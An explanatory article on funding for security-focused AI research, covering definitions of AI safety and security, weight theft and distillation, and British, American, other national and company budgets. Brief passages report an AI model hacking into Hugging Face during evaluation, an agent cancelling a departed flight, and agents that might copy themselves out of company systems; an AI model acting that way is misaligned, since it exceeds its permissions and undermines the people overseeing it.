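# Security-focused research funding and technical security work as a way to reduce AI risk

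## What is security-focused AI research, and who pays for it?

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced £165 million for defences against biological threats, £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes and £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI systems. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also listed up to £200 million in free use of AI models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

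The package is an example of security-focused AI research funding, which is money or in-kind support for work that makes AI systems harder to steal, corrupt or misuse, makes their behaviour more reliable, or strengthens society against attacks carried out with AI. Funders hope this work will make serious harm from AI less likely or less severe.

The field was much narrower ten years ago. Early researchers mostly studied how to craft inputs that fool a classifier (a program that sorts images, for example) or how an attacker might slip bad examples into its training data, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the security company Irregular, the think tank RAND and others. A fooled classifier did limited damage because it was a small part of a larger system. Since about 2020, AI models have begun to write software, carry out multi-step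 tasks and support whole businesses, and the research has widened with them.

### Models, weights and compute

Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, writing a program or answering a chemistry question. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are current families of such models.

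Each of these systems contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and other data, and when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that it does slightly better next time. These numbers are the model weights, and they hold most of what the developer paid for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model where the developer can't monitor it. Some developers publish their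 weights on purpose. These open-weight models help researchers who have little money, but nobody can recall a model once it has been released.

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run a model. Outside researchers also need someone to supply them with compute for their tests. To test a safeguard against ten thousand different attacks, for example, a team has to run the model at least ten thousand times.

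### Safety and security

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, including unintended harm. AI security research aims to protect AI systems from attackers, and to protect people and infrastructure from attackers who use AI. People usually tell the two apart by whether an attacker is involved.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an old problem from communications to explain why an adversary makes such a difference. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation on the text he receives, and if the two numbers disagree, he knows that noise has damaged it. But if an adversary, Eve, is on the line, she can alter the message and compute a fresh checksum for the altered version, and Bob will notice nothing. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret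 key only she and Bob hold. The damage to the message could be identical in both cases, but the checksum doesn't work against Eve because she can study it and work around it.

If a diagnostic AI system misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, that is a problem for safety research, but if somebody has planted false examples in the training data to cause such errors, it is a problem for security research.

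Security and safety research overlap when an attacker manipulates a chatbot into helping with a crime. For instance, developers train chatbots to refuse requests for malicious code. Attackers look for wordings that get around the refusal, which is known as jailbreaking, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read, which is a form of prompt injection. Security researchers study this manipulation because it is an attack, but the trained refusal it defeats is a product of safety research.

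The line between safety and security also blurs in ordinary engineering. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) must get approval for any refund above $50. An attacker might trick the agent into breaking the rule, or the agent might break it by mistake. Hong and colleagues argue that whether the rule is a safety or a security requirement depends on which danger one has in mind, not on the rule's wording. They also reviewed 80 published tests of agent safety and security and found that 85% included no requirement precise enough to check.

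Researchers also define "safety" and "security" differently, which affects budget totals. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and limits security to resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak. Lin and colleagues put deliberate misuse under security, and Gekker and colleagues also use the term for containing AI agents that may themselves be malicious. A grant for stopping a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen therefore counts as safety spending under the report's definition and as security spending under Lin's. A national total for "AI security" can rise because the definition changed, even if research funding did not.

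*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) draws the line between safety and security differently. It measures safety against the risk that a society will tolerate, and security against a policy that the system's owner writes. On that view, a company could enforce its own policy perfectly and still run a system that the public would call unsafe. The paper also notes that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that developers who borrow the terms of safety and security engineering without the rigour may give people a false sense of assurance.

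### What the research protects

It often helps to ask what a piece of research protects, and from what. Some research protects the model from thieves, who want its weights, and from saboteurs, who want to change it. According to Gekker and colleagues, the weights now represent billions of dollars of research and attract foreign intelligence services. Saboteurs may poison the training data or hide code in the system during development so that it later obeys someone else.

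A developer can also copy much of a model's ability without touching its weights, by training a "student" model to imitate the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. In September 2026, three American agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA) warned that six China-based companies had done this on an industrial scale to American frontier models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights better does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers, so the stronger model's developer has to detect suspicious customers.

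Other research protects people against misuse of the model. The danger here comes from the user, such as a criminal looking for a flaw in a hospital's software, and the model may be working just as its developer built it. Researchers can try to make the model refuse such requests, or to detect them. They can also strengthen the target without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues give examples that need no AI: firms that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and an organisation with offline backups can rebuild its computer systems without paying a ransom. This is work on resilience, society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm when an attack or failure occurs.

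The last kind of research also protects people, but from a model that acts wrongly by itself. In a mundane example, Hong and colleagues found that an agent in a simulated airline used for testing could cancel a flight that had already departed, because the rule against doing so appeared only in its written instructions and no software enforced it. In a more alarming case, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, while the company was evaluating them, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Alignment research tries to prevent such behaviour by making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Other researchers assume that alignment will sometimes fail, and work on limiting what an agent can access and detecting when it misbehaves.

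Success in one of these areas can leave the others unprotected. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still sell a very capable assistant to fraudsters. A model that refuses every criminal request may stop refusing if a thief steals the weights and retrains it. But some defences help in more than one area. The barriers that keep intruders away from the weights may also stop a misbehaving agent from copying itself out of the company's systems.

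### Who pays, and in what form

Governments, AI companies, foundations and pooled funds, which combine several donors' money under one management, pay for security-focused AI research for different reasons. A company has a commercial interest in guarding its own weights. It has much less interest in screening DNA orders or protecting a water utility, because everyone shares the benefit and little of it returns to the company as revenue. Bengio and colleagues give this as a reason why individual organisations invest too little in resilience, and why public agencies and donors have had a role in it.

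In practice, the kinds of funder overlap. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit with close ties to a company. The $2 million Societal Resilience Fund is a pooled fund, but its named backers, Microsoft and OpenAI, are both companies. The British government intends its new AI Biosecurity Lab to draw on public money, philanthropy and company support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

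Public money usually begins as an appropriation, a sum that a legislature approves for a stated purpose and period. An agency can spend it on its own laboratory or award grants, which pay a university, charity or company for proposed work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. AISI, for example, has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 for projects on safeguarding societal systems. Prizes are paid after the result is achieved, so competitors carry more of the risk of failure.

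Besides money, a funder can provide compute or lend staff, which is valuable when few people have the right skills. An AI company can also offer model credits, which give free or discounted use of its models. The company values these credits at its own prices.

### How to read a headline figure

Announcements combine these different things, and sometimes include items that have little to do with security. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) labels the whole British package as security funding, while EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £415 million of the £621 million in itemised AI spending as security. Once the unrelated items are excluded, three checks reduce most figures.

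The size of programme that a sum can support depends on how many years the money has to last. £100 million over two years can support a programme five times as large as £100 million over ten. HM Treasury gave a sum "per year" for research on AI and jobs but no period for AISI's £120 million, so readers can't work out from its announcement alone what the institute can spend next year.

Funding totals can combine cash with credits. The Cabinet Office described the biosecurity lab as having up to £300 million behind it. Of that, £100 million is government funding, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits, compute, access to models and technical support. Credits cannot pay salaries or buy laboratory freezers, and their stated value may be well above what the extra use costs the company that gives them. But they are nearly as good as cash for a team that spends most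 of its budget on running models and would have chosen that company's models anyway.

Announced funding may not be new money, because a minister can announce the same sum twice or move an existing budget under a new name. The word "additional" suggests that the money is new, but readers can't judge how large the increase is without knowing the existing budget.

Suppose a government announces a four-year "£240 million AI Security Mission". A company is providing £80 million of the total in model credits, and another £60 million is the existing budget of a research institute that the government has moved into the Mission. That leaves £100 million in new cash, an average of £25 million a year.

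If a researcher costs £250,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, £25 million a year pays for 100 researchers. Someone who read the headline figure as an annual cash budget would have expected 960. The £25 million is an average, and spending may be lower in the early years because new programmes take time to hire. If the Mission spent £10 million in the first year, £20 million in the second, £30 million in the third and £40 million in the fourth, it could afford only 40 researchers at first. The Mission also gets credits worth £20 million a year at list prices. If the researchers use half of them before they expire, the credits are worth at most £10 million a year to the research.

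## What have governments committed?

Britain and the United States both run government centres that test frontier models, but Britain has committed far more money to its centre. In October 2026, British ministers promised the AI Security Institute £120 million on top of the roughly £60 million a year it already had. The US Congress set aside at most $10 million for the US centre for fiscal 2026. Most other governments have published smaller sums, or none that can be compared.

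### The British package

The £415 million for security in Britain's October package has four parts. The largest is £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million is for the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million is for disease surveillance and for medicines and vaccines against priority pathogens. AISI receives £120 million. Another £70 million goes to a new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will look for weaknesses in the computer systems behind critical infrastructure. The last £60 million is for a National Cyber Shield, including £25 million that HM Treasury has reserved for a challenge fund open to British AI and cyber-security innovators.

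The other £206 million has little to do with security. According to a Reuters report carried by KSEV Radio, £60 million will go into a state fund that invests in British AI companies and another £60 million into AI research and procurement contracts. The rest is for regional mayors (£30 million), research on AI's economic effects (£23 million), a chip design academy (£18 million) and a prize for AI solutions to public policy problems (£15 million). The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence authority, will also get money to expand in Manchester, but ministers didn't say how much.

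John Healey, the Chancellor, presented the full Budget four days later, on 28 October. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the AI measures at more than £700 million and noted that the government had previewed much of the package beforehand. The two announcements therefore overlap, and adding them together would double-count some of the money. The Budget confirmed all four security items at the same amounts.

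It also added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will monitor AI agents and respond when they operate outside their intended controls, and £24 million to improve cyber security in public services such as hospitals, schools and local councils. These additions bring the security items to £479 million. Healey's government also plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which could shift some of the cost of better security onto companies without new public spending.

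Neither the Treasury nor Koopman gives the periods that the security sums cover. An annual average for the laboratory would mislead even if the period were known, because laboratories need a lot of money early on for buildings and equipment, and less each year afterwards for staff and supplies. If ministers have budgeted only for the early years, somebody will have to fund the running costs later.

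The sums are large compared with those for earlier British programmes. The government launched its Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of universities, intelligence agencies and industry, with an initial £8.22 million and invited companies to add more, Brian Sims reported in *Security Matters*. The new vulnerability centre alone has more than eight times that initial funding.

### What AISI can spend in a year

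AISI is the only part of the package whose existing budget is public, which makes it possible to estimate how much difference the new money makes. A year before the package, AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published research budgets that gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four financial years (DSIT, 2025). Those four years total £240 million, from April 2026 to March 2030.

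Before October 2026, AISI was facing a small cut. The ministry described the £60 million as enough to maintain current operations, but the sum doesn't rise with prices. If inflation ran at 2% a year, it would buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27.

If the extra £120 million covers the same four years as the existing £240 million plan, AISI would have £360 million in total, or £90 million a year. That is 50% more than the plan and 36% more than AISI had in 2025/26.

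But more than half of 2026/27 had passed when Healey announced the money, and a new programme can't spend much before it has hired people. If the £120 million starts in April 2027 and lasts three years, it adds £40 million a year, bringing AISI's annual budget to £100 million. If the government wants it spent in two years, AISI would have £120 million a year until March 2029 and then drop back to £60 million, so it would have to cut staff or contracts just after expanding.

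| Period of the extra £120 million | Added per year | AISI's budget in those years |
|---|---|---|
| Four years from April 2026 | £30 million | £90 million |
| Three years from April 2027 | £40 million | £100 million |
| Two years from April 2027 | £60 million | £120 million |

These estimates assume that the £120 million is in addition to the 2025 plan, though the Treasury did not publish a revised budget line with its announcement. DSIT also said its figures are only a guide, because it may move money between years or take it away from programmes that spend too slowly.

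Even £120 million a year would be a small part of British public research spending. DSIT plans to spend £58.5 billion on research over the four years, and AISI's original £240 million is about 0.4% of that. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds many kinds of speculative science, has £1.22 billion for the same period.

### The American testing centre

The American counterpart of AISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under the Trump administration, and is now called CAISSI.

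A law that both chambers of Congress passed in January gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, which runs from October 2025 to September 2026. In the accompanying statement, legislators told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that on expanding its work through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given the centre less without going against Congress.

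People who quote these figures often miss this distinction. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators for more money. Their letter, ARI (2026), described the sum as "$10 million allocated" to the centre. The signatories wanted Congress to provide more than either figure but did not name an amount.

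NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million and 93 positions for AI in 2026, or about $600,000 per position including computing, contracts and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would support about 16 or 17 people. The real number could be quite different, since testing frontier models may need more computing than NIST's other AI work, and companies may give the centre free access to their models.

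AISI's £60 million is worth about $80 million at the exchange rate Reuters gave in reporting the British package. Even before its increase, the British institute therefore had around eight times the American centre's maximum funding. The gap is narrower if all of NIST's AI work is counted, but much of that work is on general measurement and standards rather than security.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has proposed a bill that would give the centre a permanent basis in law. Under a June 2026 text of the bill, the Commerce Department would have 60 days after enactment to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST (House Science Committee, 2026). The centre would evaluate risks from AI to national and economic security and work with companies that volunteer, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan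 AI Legislation*.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, or $120 million in total. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte himself called this "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre would need. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favoured a higher figure but feared that settling it now might delay the bill. The committee unanimously approved the bill with the $20 million figure unchanged.

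An authorisation of $100 million a year would have been larger than NIST's entire AI budget. At $600,000 a position, it would have paid for more than 160 people, but the bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte offered to remove that limit but withdrew that offer too. If funding rose sharply and the limit stayed, the centre would probably shift towards outside contracts and computing.

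### From authorisation to spending

Even if Obernolte's bill becomes law, the centre won't automatically receive $20 million. In the US, an authorisation creates a programme or permits it to continue, and usually names a sum that Congress may provide. A separate law, the appropriation, provides the money. Different committees write the two laws, and appropriators often provide less than the authorised sum and can provide nothing.

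Congress can also fund something that no authorising law names, as it does now with the centre. In January it gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026, months before the House Science Committee approved the bill to put the centre into law. So the $10 million is actual budget authority, the $20 million is a proposed authorisation, and the $100 million isn't in any pending bill.

After an appropriation, the agency still has to obligate the money by signing contracts, awarding grants or employing staff. Payments follow, sometimes years later. NIST's budget submission shows that Congress appropriated $154.1 million in fiscal 2025 for the NIST programme that covers AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and that NIST obligated $138.6 million. Across its main research account, NIST carried $81 million of unobligated money into the next year. NIST can still use the money it carried forward,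 but the 2025 appropriation overstates the programme's activity that year.

The administration may also want to spend the money differently than Congress intended. The fiscal 2026 law requires agencies to submit spending plans within 45 days and to get approval before moving money between programmes, according to Federal Budget IQ. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* argues that the 2027 laws need stronger rules like these to stop the administration from delaying or redirecting research funds. The foundation is an advocacy group for public science, but delays are a practical problem for a small centre, which can lose half its hiring year to a six-month delay.

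### Fiscal 2027

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a full-year budget for NIST. Congress passed a stopgap law (a continuing resolution) that ran to 11 December. Such laws usually let agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate but bar them from starting new programmes. If NIST applied that rate to the centre's $10 million ceiling, the centre could spend up to about $2 million over those 72 days.

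In early December Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, proposed moving the deadline to 19 March 2027. The 8 December draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) contains full-year budgets for Congress itself, military construction and veterans' affairs, but NIST and the National Science Foundation would stay on temporary funding for nearly half the fiscal year.

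The president's April budget request would raise NIST's AI budget from $56 million to $73 million and add 34 positions. This is the only programme increase in the agency's request. NIST's total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although $663 million of that reduction comes from one-off projects that legislators had added for particular places and institutions. Funding for cybersecurity and privacy research at NIST would fall from $88 million to $85 million. The $73 million covers AI work throughout the agency, so CAISI's share can't be determined from that figure.

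The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* puts the bill that funds NIST, along with the Justice Department, NASA and others, at $77.3 billion, about $670 million less than the year before. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills on 12 November, and its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.1 billion for the same agencies. The $3.7 billion difference is dozens of times larger than everything NIST spends on AI. The centre's budget is therefore too small to be an obstacle to a deal, but negotiators looking for savings may not give it much attention either.

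### Science, defence and intelligence research

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of America's academic research, including computer science. It received $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026. The president requested $3.96 billion for 2027, a cut of nearly 55%, while telling the foundation to prioritize AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The House bill would provide $7.0 billion, 20% below the current level, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

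Only a small part of this money is for making AI safe or secure, and the foundation doesn't clearly separate it from the rest. One programme specifically for this purpose, on the safety of systems that learn from data, made its first awards in 2023. They totalled $10.9 million, some of it from private philanthropy. A grant for a mathematical method of checking software could matter just as much to AI security but be listed under a heading that doesn't mention AI.

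The foundation also received $30 million in 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers and students access to computing, data and models. Obernolte, who worries that advanced research will otherwise happen only inside large companies, has sponsored a bill to make the pilot permanent. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0. Safety researchers can benefit from the scheme, but so can people working on medicine or materials, so the full $30 million should not be counted as security funding.

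Spending on defence research is harder to count. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, announced in 2018 that it would invest more than $2 billion in AI over several years. Most of that was for making AI more capable and useful to the armed forces. Some DARPA programmes study how to attack and protect military AI systems, and between 2023 and 2025 the agency ran a competition with nearly $30 million in prizes for AI that finds and repairs software flaws. A fair total would require going through the agency's budget programme by programme and deciding which parts to include.

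The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has publicly described TrojAI, its programme for detecting hidden malicious behaviour in trained models. The US government publishes its total intelligence spending but keeps most of the breakdown secret. American public spending on AI security is therefore larger than the NIST figures suggest, by an amount that outsiders can't calculate.

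### Other governments

In its April 2024 budget, Canada's federal government promised C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, which it launched that November. This was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package devoted mostly to computing and industry.

India allocated an even smaller share to safety. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about ₹103.7 billion over five years. Of that, ₹204.6 million, or 0.2%, went to a part of the mission called "Safe and Trusted AI". That is about ₹41 million a year, or roughly half a million US dollars. India has since built its AI safety institute around this part of the mission, and the institute works mostly through existing universities.

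Singapore set up a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with S$50 million and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. That money was also meant for research on privacy and secure data sharing, so only part of it is comparable with AISI's budget. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own institute in late 2025.

The European Union funds AI research through its general science programmes and enforces its AI law through the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of contracts to help the office assess dangers from general-purpose models, such as their use in developing weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The EU's total spending on AI safety is higher, because that sum excludes the office's staff and safety projects elsewhere in the research budget.

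Comparable figures are hard to find for France, Japan, South Korea and China, mainly because these countries built their institutes out of existing bodies. France created its national institute for evaluating and securing AI in January 2025 by bringing together the national cyber-security agency, the computer science institute Inria and two other bodies, without founding a new legal entity. Japan placed its institute in a government agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea placed its own in a state electronics laboratory. China's equivalent is a network of universities, think tanks and state laboratories. The host organisations' budgets pay for at least part of the work in all four countries, so a missing figure doesn't mean zero spending.

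### Comparing the figures

The table below lists the main sums in national currencies. It leaves out the American requests and authorisations because Congress hasn't appropriated the money. A dash marks an average that can't be calculated because the period is unclear.

| Government and recipient | Total | Period | Annual average | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI, existing plan | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | Testing and research |
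| UK: AISI, addition | £120 million | Not given | £30 million if spread over the same four years | Testing, research and technical standards |
| UK: biosecurity initiative | £165 million | Not given | – | Laboratory, surveillance and countermeasures |
| UK: vulnerability centre and Cyber Shield | £130 million | Not given | – | Cyber defence |
| UK: Budget additions | £64 million | Not given | – | Responding to rogue agents; security of public services |
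| US: NIST's AI work | At least $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | At least $55 million | Research, measurement and standards |
| US: testing centre, within the $55 million | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Testing and standards |
| US: AI research resource | $30 million | Fiscal 2026 | $30 million | Computing and data for researchers |
| Canada: safety institute | C$50 million | Five years | C$10 million | Safety research |
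| India: Safe and Trusted AI | ₹204.6 million | Five years | ₹41 million | Research projects and tools |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Unclear | – | Privacy, trust and AI safety research |
| Australia: safety institute | A$29.9 million | Unclear | – | Testing and advice |
| EU: AI Office contracts | About €9 million | Several years | – | Outside help with assessing models |
| France, Japan, South Korea, China | No comparable figure | – | – | Institutes within existing bodies |

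Converting everything into dollars would make the table look more exact than it is. Some governments employ researchers, while others give grants. When AISI hires an engineer, its budget covers the salary, pension, office and computing. When India funds a university project, the university often already pays the professor, and the grant covers only the extra costs. The same amount of research can therefore look much cheaper in a country that relies on grants. Salaries also differ, so half a million dollars supports more researchers in Chennai than in London or San Francisco.

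The bigger difficulty is deciding what to include. New British funding is £120 million if only frontier model testing is counted, £160 million with the unit for rogue agents, £314 million with the cyber-defence items as well, and £479 million once biosecurity is also added. The American total for fiscal 2026 could be $10 million for the testing centre alone, $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, or $143 million with NIST's cybersecurity and privacy research included.

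Counting cyber defence can turn an increase in funding into a decrease. The president's budget request for 2027 would add $17 million to NIST's AI work but cut about forty times as much, $707 million, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA helps to defend American infrastructure and already has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Most of its work isn't AI research, so a narrow count would rightly leave it out, but it helps hospitals and water utilities that AI-assisted attackers might target.

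## What have companies and foundations committed?

The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, far more than any government has committed to AI security, but it has set no deadline and must divide the money between AI and medicine. Most private commitments are also hard to quantify. Companies publish large figures for what they give to outsiders, often as their own products, but disclose much less about what they spend on the safety and security of their own models.

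### What companies spend on their own models

Outsiders learn about this internal work mainly from safety frameworks, in which a company describes the dangerous abilities it will test for and the protections it will add if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all have one. Developers also publish system cards with test results for new models. Readers can learn from these documents how a model did on a biology test, but usually not what the testing cost or how many people worked on it.

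Anthropic's framework came closest to a staffing figure. Its 2025 versions estimated that protecting the company's most sensitive models would take roughly 5–10% of employees, which is a forecast rather than a count of existing staff. Google DeepMind's main team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most tasks) wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. It had therefore nearly doubled, but it didn't give its starting size. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that, by his estimate, the company's group working on AGI safety had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16.

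Microsoft and Meta have given much larger numbers, but for much broader work. Microsoft said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers had worked on its Secure Future Initiative, which covers the security of all its products. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had 40,000 people working on "safety and security", but they mostly deal with harmful content and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Neither number is a good measure of security work on frontier models. xAI's August 2025 framework sets limits for its models' test results but gives no headcount or budget.

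Compute is even harder to divide up. Anthropic's 2026 securities filing describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, according to the economist Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The same chip can run safety experiments and serve customers, so a company has to log the purpose of each job to know how much compute goes to safety. Gan also reports that one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes any safety research as well as the training of new models. Gan's model assumes that 5% of compute goes to safety, but no company has disclosed that figure.

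Even a complete log would leave hard cases. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over that period.

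The words "to date" greatly limited OpenAI's promise because they fixed the amount of compute pledged, even if the company's total grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and then doubled its total every year. The 20 units it pledged would have been 5% of its 400 units by July 2025, and would be 1.25% of its 1,600 units by July 2027, when the four years end. It was also unclear whether the team was meant to have the use of all 20 units throughout or receive 5 units' worth each year until the total reached 20.

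OpenAI seems to have delivered little on either reading. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that month. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

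This doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Kahn's sources were anonymous, more than three of the four years remained, and alignment work by other teams might count toward the promise. In August 2024 the chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". Altman presented this as the original promise, but it no longer mentioned the 2023 stock, so it could cover far more compute. It also no longer mentioned superintelligence, so it could cover work such as stopping ChatGPT from giving abusive answers, which a company selling a chatbot has to do anyway.

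If Kahn's account is right, the team had to compete for chips with the rest of the company, and the pledge gave it no way to secure them. OpenAI could have made a stronger pledge by promising a number of chip-hours each year, defining what work counted, and letting an auditor check the logs. Without these terms, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was keeping its word, and the team had no agreed number to hold its managers to.

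### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI (Inside Philanthropy). It became very rich on paper in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and gave it a stake of about 26%. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes *The New York Times*. It had started that year with about $14 million on hand.

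The foundation announced its $25 billion pledge at the time of the restructuring and gave no time frame, according to Fortune (2026). The money is for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", but the foundation hasn't published the split. It also defines resilience more broadly than security. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the programme, lists four areas: engineered pandemics, the cyber security of critical systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The work on young people, for example, will begin with research on their learning, development and relationships, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*.

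The foundation's grants have grown quickly from a low base. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), the foundation's chair, Taylor, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes, which also include jobs and community groups. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). If approvals count as investment, it reached its target early. At $1 billion a year, it would need more than 25 years to spend the $25 billion it pledged, because some of the current grants fall outside the pledge.

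It is unclear how much of the approved $1 billion is for resilience. Zaremba wrote in June that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Its other announcements in 2026 included $100 million for life sciences, $50 million for 163 community non-profits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026), and more than $125 million for health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). Resilience accounts for about a third of the total of these four sums. The same share of the $1 billion would be about $320 million, though the grants missing from this list could easily change the proportion. The $130 million alone is about one and a half times AISI's annual budget before its October increase.

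Nearly all of the foundation's $167 billion is tied to OpenAI's shares, so the foundation can't spend it directly. It has to sell some shares or find another source of cash, and the amount it can raise depends on how well OpenAI does. OpenAI filed confidentially in June to go public, which would make the shares easier to sell.

### Grants from companies and other foundations

Separately from the foundation, OpenAI the company committed $1 billion to cyber-defence in September 2026, starting with operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The support consists of AI tools, training and technical help, so much of it is probably OpenAI's own products and staff time. The company's earlier cyber-security grant programme began with $1 million, and OpenAI added $10 million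 in credits in February 2026, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, also relies mostly on credits. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to organisations looking for flaws in important software, and $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

Some companies also fund individual researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for each project on the safety of open-weight models. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) reports that OpenAI is paying stipends to outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027 and giving them access to its models and technical support.

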